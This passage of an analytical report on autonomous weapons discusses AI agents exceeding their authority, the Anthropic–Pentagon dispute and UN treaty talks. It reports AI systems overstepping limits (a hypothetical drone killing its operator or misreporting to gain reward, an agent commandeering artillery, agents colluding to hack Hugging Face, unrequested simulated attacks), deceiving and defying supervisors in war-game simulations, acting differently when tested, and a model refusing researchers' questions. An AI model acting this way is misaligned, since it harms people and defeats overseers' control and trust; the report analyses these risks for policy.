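The story does show how a penalty can fail. Suppose the drone finds ten sites and earns 10 points for each one it destroys, but its operator would refuse three of the attacks. The table gives the drone's score for four behaviors, using invented figures.

| Scoring rule | Obey the operator | Kill the operator | Destroy the tower | Mislead the operator into approving all ten |
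|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per site destroyed | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, less 50 for killing the operator | 70 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 points per site destroyed with approval | 70 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The penalty discourages the drone from killing its operator, but the drone can still gain 30 points by silencing him some other way. Rewarding only approved attacks works better, because a drone without an operator then earns nothing. The drone can still gain by misreporting what it sees to get an attack approved, for instance by leaving out the friendly patrol parked beside a missile site.

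The story is very weak evidence about real drones. A program that learns by trial and error can only learn tactics that its simulation allows, so someone would have had to include an operator and a tower that the drone could attack. The War Zone asked why engineers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks entirely. It also asked whether a drone that needed approval for every strike had somehow rewritten its own limits. A simple fixed check on each proposed attack, like the one that can restrain in-mission learning, would have stopped the drone from attacking either the operator or the tower.

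### Exceeding an order while carrying it out

A general-purpose model makes the story harder to dismiss. Such models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, learn from vast amounts of text and other data and can attempt almost any task that someone describes. With access to other software, such a model can work as an agent that plans its own steps. Its training data already describe operators, radio links and permissions, so it could connect the tower with the operator's orders without thousands of simulated flights.

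Suppose an army puts an AI agent in charge of several drones and orders it to keep a bridge open until a convoy crosses at dawn. The drones may attack enemy vehicles within two kilometres of the bridge. Before dawn, the agent detects enemy artillery nine kilometres away, preparing to shell the bridge. It sends a neighbouring battery an urgent request to fire on the guns and takes over another unit's relay drone to watch them. The battery destroys the guns and the convoy crosses. But no officer responsible for that area approved the strike, and a friendly patrol that relied on the relay drone has lost its radio link.

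The agent identified every object correctly. Engineers can test a faulty sensor on pictures, count its mistakes and improve it, but a better sensor here would only have found the artillery sooner. Chin and colleagues separate failures of sensing from failures of alignment. They also distinguish two directions of alignment, since a subsystem's goals have to fit both the higher goals of the whole system and the goals of the other subsystems around it. The agent served the army's higher goal, the safe passage of the convoy, at the expense of the patrol.

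The two-kilometre limit also worked, since no drone crossed it, but the agent got its result through an artillery battery that the limit did not cover. Limits on the agent's own weapons are therefore not enough. The army would need a check at every weapon and system that can receive the agent's requests, and gun crews would have to know which requests come from a machine and what it is allowed to ask for.

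### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, came into public dispute in February 2026 over whether general-purpose AI models are fit for weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

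In autumn 2025 the US defence department told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and allow it "for all lawful uses". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that other AI companies reportedly received the same request. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

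The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons, those with no human in the loop, "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier models, the most capable ones, are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He warned that using the models this way would put civilians and American troops at risk. He said he had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but it had not accepted.

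His statement gives no failure rate and no threshold for an acceptable one. The department may have seen more than the public, since he told it by email that Anthropic's proposals reflected the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

In the replies below, department officials mostly addressed who decides how Claude may be used, and did not claim that it could run a weapon reliably. According to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, and was asking only to use it for "all lawful purposes". Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations,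 called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

The principle of responsible command gives the department some support on that question. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A crew with fifteen seconds to stop a missile could not make that call, and a company executive is not in the chain of command. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its terms of use. Those terms were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used Claude. A supplier that refuses to sell for one purpose also leaves the government free to buy elsewhere.

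The US directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them, so a contract allowing "all lawful purposes" would keep them available, even if the department does not want them now.

### What the courts decided

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results.

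The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute before it concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the judge found no sign that Anthropic was one. She concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel designation under another statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this statute covers manipulation by "any person", hostile or not. The appeals court held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even though the company cannot alter a model once it is in use.

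The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the appeals court found that fear reasonable. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This appears to be the episode at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version, as the California order notes.

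This is also an argument about reliability. A weapon that refuses a lawful order fails its commander. A refusal that comes from a supplier's training may surprise him, whereas a block on unlawful attacks set by his own government should not. The two sides agreed more than their language suggests. Amodei thought the models too unreliable to fire without supervision, while Michael's memorandum called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned of operating a "black box". The government also conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. If that is true, changing suppliers will not solve the army's problem.

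Neither case depended on whether a language model can safely control a weapon, and neither is necessarily over. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes a split outcome in which the California injunction and the designation in Washington both stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request in November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, given its record.

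Other developers accepted terms that Anthropic would not, though little about those terms is public. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal just as Anthropic was losing its own. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was angry and writing about a competitor. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, so employees do not always agree with their companies' contracts.

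### Agents outside their authority

Better evidence about reliability came later in 2026, from agents working on computers. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose of the attack was probably to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. If so, the agents were still pursuing their assigned task by means that nobody had approved, like the agent at the bridge.

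Identical weapons can fail together because they share a fault, and weapons that communicate can also spread a bad plan to others. An army that sends its drones in separate waves to contain a fault would lose some of that protection if the waves could communicate. About 500 agents did not take part in the attack, though the figure alone does not show whether they rejected it or never had the chance to join.

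The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how often models attack targets outside their assignment. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack, without being asked to, in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. The tests took place entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off.

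These figures count completed attacks, so they depend on both how often a model tried and how often it succeeded. If both models had tried in 40 per cent of runs, the older one would have succeeded in about 16 per cent of its attempts and the newer one in 73 per cent. The increase could therefore reflect greater skill without a greater tendency to stray. That distinction would help an engineer looking for the cause, but a commander would still have to worry about successful attacks.

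Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly exceeded what they were authorised to do. Anthropic's website now carries a notice, below Amodei's February statement, about three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In September OpenAI shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays an account that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

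*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 military simulation in which five language models played national leaders and another model described the consequences of their decisions. All five escalated their conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, some deceived others without being instructed to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Enhanced reasoning did not eliminate this behavior. But both experiments were role-plays in which the strikes happened only in text, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

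### Whether the evidence applies to weapons

The 29.2 per cent figure comes from the institute's test of a model's hacking abilities with safeguards off, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often a weapon would exceed its orders. An army could keep the safeguards on and add its own. A model on a computer network may also be able to reach another target with a few commands, whereas a drone in flight has far fewer options.

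A weapon may also use a much narrower model. A program that compares camera images with a stored map and picks an aim point can hit the wrong building, but it cannot request support from an artillery battery. Most of the autonomous weapons in this report use narrow models like this, and the evidence about agents applies mainly to systems that use a general-purpose model to choose targets, assign them to weapons or coordinate an attack. In such a system, the agent directing the drones may issue instructions that nobody authorised, even if every drone follows its instructions exactly.

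The cases show that capable models sometimes go beyond their authorised scope, without anyone telling them to, in order to complete a task. They also show that two leading developers had not managed to prevent this by the autumn of 2026, despite strong commercial reasons to do so.

Combat would remove some of the conditions that limited the harm in these cases. An enemy can mislead an agent about what its commander wants, as well as fool a sensor about what an object is. A false report that friendly troops have left a village might lead the agent to treat an attack there as within its orders. Human staff officers also fall for false reports, but they can check them against what they know of the unit and its commander.

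Time pressure weakens supervision. If the agent at the bridge has a plan of 200 steps and an officer needs five seconds to check each one, the full check will take about 17 minutes, and the artillery may have fired by then. The officer will probably read a summary written by the agent instead.

Losing radio contact with an agent is an even greater concern. OpenAI's agents began on the company's own systems, where it was in an excellent position to watch them. Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on the 16th. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), it was not until the 20th that OpenAI found its own agents were probably responsible. A commander who has lost radio contact with an agent may learn from the people it hit that it has done something similar.

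People can lose control of an agent without losing control of everything above it. Chin and colleagues treat control as something people can have at one level and lack at another. OpenAI lost control of its agents but was still able to contain them. An army could likewise survive an agent that exceeds its orders if the agent directs four drones with one warhead each, but it would be in a much worse position if the agent could call on every battery in the division.

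### Whether reliability will improve

Amodei qualifies his objection to autonomous weapons with the word "today". One reader in a forum thread about his announcement, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), found it odd that the company objected to surveillance on moral grounds but treated autonomous weapons as "not wrong but early".

He may be right that the models will become reliable enough. Developers now measure how often their models exceed their authority, and OpenAI's decision to hold one back suggests that they take the results seriously. But a more skilful model does not necessarily stay within its limits better, and it can do more damage when it exceeds them. The institute's results got worse from one model to the next from the same developer.

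Longer missions can also cancel out gains in reliability. If an agent stays within its authority in 99.9 per cent of its steps, and each step is independent, the chance that it completes a 200-step mission without exceeding its authority is 0.999 to the power 200, or about 82 per cent. If engineers make it ten times as reliable, so that it exceeds its authority in one step in 10,000, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. But a commander who trusts the better agent may give it a 2,000-step mission, and the chance then falls back to about 82 per cent.

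A model's good record may not carry over to its replacement. According to the California order, Anthropic cannot update a Claude model the way companies update ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace it completely. The department and its cloud suppliers then test the new model before use, with prompts that resemble real work. An army would similarly have to collect new evidence for each replacement.

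Tests of a general-purpose model may mislead because the model might recognise that it is being tested. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's safety policy lists this ability, called "evaluation awareness", among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control. Such a model might stay within its limits during a test and exceed them in battle. A faulty camera performs as badly in the laboratory as it does under the same conditions in the field, so 3,000 perfect trials would be stronger evidence about a camera than about the model.

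### A permanent or a conditional ban

On its own, the argument from reliability supports only a conditional ban, because a government that rejects these weapons only because the models fail too often has no reason to reject them once the models stop failing. A permanent ban needs a premise that still holds however reliable the models become, such as the principle that only a lawful human authority may set a weapon's mission. That principle would permanently exclude an agent that is free to choose its own missions, but not one that dependably keeps to the missions it receives.

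It is hard to decide when the condition has been met. The developer wants to sell the model, and an army at war wants to use it, so neither is a good judge. Rival states would also have to convince each other that it has been met. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could tell apart two missiles that looked the same by measuring the neutrons they emitted. They argue that AI has no comparable measurement. Methods for examining the inside of a model are not yet good enough to produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

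A conditional ban could therefore last a long time if the parties had to agree that the models were ready, or end quickly if each government could certify its own models. Amodei does not say who should decide whether the models are ready. He asks for "proper guardrails" as well as better models, so he would presumably not accept a low error rate alone.

A useful condition would require testing an agent in the situations where exceeding its authority would help it most. Testers would cut its communications link, feed it false reports and give it a task that it could finish sooner by crossing a limit. They would count failed attempts to exceed its authority as well as successful ones, and repeat the trials for every new model. The state that wanted the weapon would have to produce this evidence before using it. If opponents had to prove the weapon unreliable instead, much of their evidence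 would have to come from accidents, which armies have good reason to hide.

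## What a ban would forbid

A treaty against weapons that turn on their own side or escape command has to define the banned weapons by a property that officials can check for before anyone uses them. Governments and campaigners have proposed several such properties. One would ban no weapon now in service, while another might ban the Harpy.

### The main proposals

The narrowest proposed ban is the European one that Cottier supports, which would forbid weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. A weapon would arguably remain lawful even if a commander only chose the area it searched.

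The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft that its Dutch chair revised during the talks. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), starts from a broad definition. It covers any system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. Both the Harpy and the Phalanx gun fit this definition.

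The draft forbids far less than it defines. Nobody may use such a weapon if it is inherently indiscriminate, if it causes unnecessary suffering, or if no one could use it in compliance with humanitarian law. Nor may anyone use it if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires in the circumstances. Weapons that pass these tests are lawful, but states "should" keep them under human judgement and control by several means:

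- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- assurance that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning"
- timely deactivation, self-destruction or both

This list addresses the worries of armed forces more closely than any of the prohibitions do. It covers weapons that keep operating, weapons that rewrite their missions and weapons for which nobody is responsible. But its wording is "should", so it is advice. The last item would also allow a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as it eventually destroys itself.

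The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to keep the prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects and add two rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) links that prohibition to a separate paragraph in the July 2026 draft that required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Under the first new rule, states could not develop or use autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, or whose target profile represents people. Under the second, they could use other autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. This would exclude a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a morning, which is a military objective only because of its use and may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon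 arrives.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), civil society groups, the ICRC and many governments want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or operate without "meaningful human control", and to require such control over all other autonomous weapons. The phrase has no agreed definition, but Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the experts that September, gives some idea of what it would include. It urged states to keep four components of the draft: the responsible chain of command, operational limits, the rule that only a human may change targets and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

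The United States has an alternative to a ban, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which sets procedures for developing and using autonomous weapons but forbids no class of them. In a letter to Defence Secretary Hegseth, US Senator Gallego (2026) summarises the procedures' purpose as ensuring that weapons function as expected and intended, operate within geographic limits and allow for termination. A weapon that meets the requirements may enter service no matter how autonomous it is.

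On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, last updated in January 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The official summary, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and for fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". First Amendment Watch quotes a further instruction to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Gallego worries that a hurried revision will shorten testing or leave commanders less room for judgement, which would harm American troops and their allies. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, in which the Indian news agency IANS summarises a Washington Post investigation.

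### Five test cases

Five weapons show how the proposals differ. The first is a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, and the second is a Harpy-type munition that hunts military radars. The third is a drone whose operator picks out a tank before jamming cuts the link. The fourth is a swarm that revises its own targeting criteria in flight, with no independent check. The fifth is an armed drone that is out of contact and directed by a general-purpose AI model. The entries give the most natural reading of each proposal, but a government's lawyers could dispute several of them.

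| Weapon | European formula | Expert group's December draft | ICRC | Human Rights Watch | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's defensive gun | Permits | Permits, with advice on control | Permits | Permits if the crew has meaningful control | Permits after testing |
| Harpy-type munition | Permits | Permits if its effects are foreseeable | Permits against military radars if its effects are foreseeable | Unclear | Permits after testing |
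| Drone that finishes its attack without a link | Permits | Probably outside the definition | Probably outside the definition | Permits | Permits after testing |
| Swarm that learns during the mission | Permits if someone can still stop it | Advises against it, and forbids uses with unforeseeable effects | Forbids unless its makers can bound what it learns | Forbids | Permits if it passes the tests |
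| Drone directed by a general-purpose model | Probably permits, since a commander gave the order | Forbids uses with unforeseeable effects | Forbids unless the model proves predictable | Forbids, most likely | Permits if it passes the tests |

On 4 September 2026 the expert group's chair stated for the record how to read the definition in the final text. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, he said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" and that the group had rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. The Phalanx gun would therefore count as an autonomous weapon even when its crew approved every shot. Scharre's labels, by contrast, depend on how the crew is using it. The chair's reading is probably better for a treaty, because outsiders can examine a gun more easily than they can find out how its crew used it. But it makes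 the definition so wide that the treaty's effect would depend almost entirely on the rules that follow it.

The chair distinguished between a "specific group of targets" chosen by the people planning an attack, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the system makes its own selection. The definition covers only weapons that can make that selection. A drone that can only follow the tank its operator picked and finish the attack seems to fall outside the definition, while one sent to find tanks in a valley falls inside. But if the first drone's software could also pick a different tank after losing the original, that drone would be covered too, because the definition depends on what a weapon can do.

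The strike at Zaporizhzhia is hard to place in either category. If the petrol station was the target, the drone only finished an attack that people had chosen, but if the station was an area to search, the drone selected the propane tanks itself. The weapon's legal status under the new definition would depend on which description is correct.

The ICRC's rules protect civilians from the Harpy more than they protect the army that launches it. A friendly radar is as military in nature as an enemy one, and a seeker that recognises only the type of signal cannot tell them apart. Friendly tanks are likewise as military in nature as enemy ones. Limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature would stop them from attacking civilian objects such as buses but would do nothing to prevent fratricide. Preventing that would depend entirely on the requirements for predictability and reliability.

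The word "significantly" is hard to apply to the swarm, because the drone that learned to fire at a friendly repair truck could have got there in forty steps, each too small to notice. In September the chair chose the word "material" to describe changes because he found terms such as "substantially" ambiguous, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under either word, whether the forty steps count would still be open to argument. Turkey also recorded its understanding that the draft allows autonomous functions within parameters that a human has authorised in advance. The drone's authorised target was "enemy radar trucks" throughout, so an official defending the weapon could argue that no parameter had changed, while a critic could reply that those words no longer described what it would hit.

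None of the proposals deals well with a general-purpose model that acts through other people's weapons. When the agent at the bridge called on a neighbouring battery, human gunners carried out the attack, so it involved no autonomous weapon under any of these definitions. A rule about weapons would have to extend to the software that requests and assigns attacks. The American memorandum's phrase about AI systems that respect "operational authorities" at least concerns such software, but the memorandum instructs only one country's officials, and they have not yet said what the phrase requires.

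### Imaginary weapons and real ones

The first column of the table supports Lundgren and Wood's complaint that definitions that are hard to meet let a government denounce autonomous weapons while still buying them. The European formula clearly forbids none of the five weapons. A treaty built on such a definition could be worse than no treaty, because a defence minister could answer questions about any real weapon by pointing out that the treaty does not forbid it.

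Much of the ban's narrowness comes from France's 2019 definition, which requires that a weapon both change its own mission and operate without human supervision. If 20 of 100 weapon designs could change their missions, 30 could run unsupervised, and the two properties were unrelated, only 6 designs would have both, while 44 would have at least one. Requiring either property instead of both would make the ban about seven times as wide, but most of the added designs would be unsupervised weapons with fixed missions. These include mines and the Harpy, which armies already own and will not give up easily.

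Defenders of a narrow ban reply that it is attainable, and that states can combine it with limits on the weapons it leaves out. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. Switzerland's delegate described it in September as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others". The American delegate told the same meeting that the draft under discussion handled that structure well, and that his remaining concerns were about how it stated the law. Under this approach, a small or even empty forbidden class matters less, because a weapon outside it, such as the Harpy, would still face limits on where, for how long and in what numbers it could be used.

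That answers the complaint in principle, but the limits in the draft kept shrinking. Earlier versions restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and by August the ICRC was already asking for that rule to be restored. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, except for the minimum number needed for training and countermeasures. The chair dropped this paragraph on 3 September. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the removal.

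More was cut from the text the next day. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and still restricts systems that cannot comply.

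The complaint is therefore correct about the European formula taken alone, and the same concern applies to any deal in which states agree on the prohibition first and leave the limits for later. A government that wants to avoid restrictions will agree to ban weapons it doesn't have, then contest each limit on the ones it does. The two tiers protect against this only if they are equally binding and come into force together.

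Removing "design and development" matters particularly for rule-changing weapons. The deleted paragraph would have allowed for France's research into countermeasures while capping the number of these weapons any state could keep. A text that covers only use lets a state build as many as it likes if it promises not to activate them.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia sees no need for new rules. A week after the experts finished, its delegate told a preparatory meeting that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing arguments for additional preventive restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it. The position has some support in its opponents' texts. In resolution 80/57, the UN General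 Assembly reaffirmed that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. A treaty against uncontrollable weapons looks redundant if they are already illegal.

But humanitarian law mostly protects civilians, prisoners, the wounded and people who surrender. It barely addresses an army that kills its own able-bodied soldiers by mistake. Suppose a swarm at sea, far from any civilian ship, misreads a signal and sinks two of its own navy's frigates. This need not breach the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, because no civilians were present. The December draft would not clearly forbid using that swarm either, since it requires only that commanders anticipate and limit the weapon's effects "as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). The objection that the law already covers uncontrollable weapons is therefore weakest for weapons that might attack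 their own side, which armed forces fear most.

A ban that protects a state's own forces would have to add to the law, but many governments agreed to the 2026 text on the understanding that it adds nothing. Turkey's delegate recorded that the text creates no new obligations, that its references to human control set no standard beyond humanitarian law, and that even where it uses the word "must", it binds each state only as far as that state's existing obligations go. (Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, the source of several of those obligations.) A navy doesn't need a treaty to stop it from sinking its own frigates, but a treaty could protect allies that sail in the same waters. The crew of the British Tornado died because of American software criteria and American training, over which their own government had no say.

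A second answer is that a precise rule can usefully add to a general duty. Drivers already have a duty not to drive dangerously, but a speed limit still helps because drivers and police both know in advance what it forbids. The ICRC's ban on autonomous weapons that target people resembles a speed limit. The rule about effects that nobody can anticipate is much closer to "don't drive dangerously", and two competent ministries could apply it to the same swarm and reach opposite results. Austria's delegate warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", the same danger that Lawand saw in national weapons reviews.

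### Checking software

Any of these rules would be hard to verify. A drone that learns during its mission and one with locked weights can have the same airframe, camera and processor. Arms control has usually relied on counting or measuring things, and Fujimoto and Benz found nothing comparable to measure in AI.

Even if inspectors could recognise forbidden software when they read it, they would learn only what the drones contained on the day of the inspection. Suppose a state has 5,000 drones and has secretly loaded the software on 5 per cent of them. If the inspectors choose 60 drones at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one with the software. But after they leave, 50 technicians who each need ten minutes to update a drone could load it on all 5,000 in under 17 hours.

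Governments are also unwilling to let inspectors read the software. Turkey put on record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. One reason for this reluctance is that an enemy who obtained the code could learn how a weapon recognises a tank, and therefore how to disguise one.

Physical limits are much easier to check. An inspector can see how many missiles a drone carries, measure its fuel tank and test a mechanical timer, and a state can't alter these overnight across a whole fleet. The December draft's measures on duration and the number of attacks could partly take this form. The Hague convention's one-hour limit for unanchored mines was also a rule about a mechanism. But the properties that set rule-changing weapons apart, such as learning and the freedom to reinterpret an order, exist only in software.

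Battlefields provide some evidence afterwards, as Zaporizhzhia did, because a state that cheats in wartime will leave copies of its software in enemy territory. The December draft would also require states to investigate and report incidents, but only through internal mechanisms and only when the incidents may violate humanitarian law. A navy that lost two frigates to its own swarm would therefore not have to tell anyone.

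Cheating may be less attractive than it looks, because an army that hides a forbidden capability can't rehearse it in large exercises, where foreign satellites and spies may notice. In war, it would field thousands of weapons next to its own troops, running software that had never operated together outside a simulation. The operational risk that motivates the ban would then be greatest for the country that cheated. A desperate government might accept that risk, and private test ranges and good simulators reduce it, so it provides some deterrence but doesn't replace inspection.

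The United States avoids the problem of verification by making no commitments to other countries. A rival can read Directive 3000.09 but can't attend the tests, and an American president can order the directive rewritten without consulting other countries, as happened in June.

### Geneva, 2026

The expert group met formally for 30 days over three years, and by 3 September 2026 it looked close to agreement. France, Canada and South Korea said they could accept the chair's text as it stood, Russia asked for "fine-tuning", and the United States wanted to correct how the text described the law. According to IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors on the final day. They removed the language on predictability and reliability, and a requirement that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The Washington Post based its account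 on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government responded to the newspaper. The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, though the official date was still the 4th because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock".

These deletions count against the idea that all governments reject unpredictable weapons, since two of the strongest military powers removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" from a document that was not even binding. But they did not necessarily want erratic weapons. The chair had acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these as agreed legal terms and that states interpreted them differently. The United States also demands much the same of its own forces, since its directive requires weapons to function as intended and its June memorandum requires them to be controllable. Most likely, Washington wants predictable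 weapons but does not want other governments, or a future court, to judge whether it has them. Russia's insistence that each state should choose its own forms of control suggests a similar view. Governments do agree on what they want from their own weapons, but they are much less willing to make promises to one another about them.

Most states wanted to go further. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC puts its supporters at 163 states, according to Anews. At least 35 of those states must be outside the CCW and have no vote there. For comparison, a General Assembly resolution in December 2024 that set up a further meeting on the subject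 passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) set out beforehand. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, but the conference did not agree to them. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), describes the outcome as an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. The Swiss president of the conference said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop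 international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the broadcaster RTS.

The experts have two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

Press accounts agree that Russia opposed binding rules but differ about other countries. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying The Guardian, reports that Russia led the opposition and obstructed the talks from the first day, while the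 United States hesitated over a binding treaty but looked for wording everyone could accept. The same article names France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also reports that European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to consider one. These two statements are hard to reconcile, unless several governments would accept a protocol but would prefer not to have one. In a cautious public statement in September, China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus.

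If France did prefer a non-binding text, its position shows that a government can renounce a weapon without supporting a binding ban on it. France has argued carefully that weapons able to change their own rules are unacceptable, and a binding ban would not deny it any weapon it admits to wanting. But its diplomats would also be negotiating the second tier, whose limits would apply to weapons that French companies may hope to build.

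Decisions under the CCW require consensus, so a single party can block the next draft too. States that lose patience could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did with cluster munitions in 2008. They could then restore predictability, limits on development and perhaps the ICRC's ban on weapons that target people. This approach may work well for a humanitarian treaty, since even a partial ban can stigmatise a weapon. It works less well for a government that would give up rule-changing weapons only if its rivals did the same, because those rivals are the most likely to stay out.
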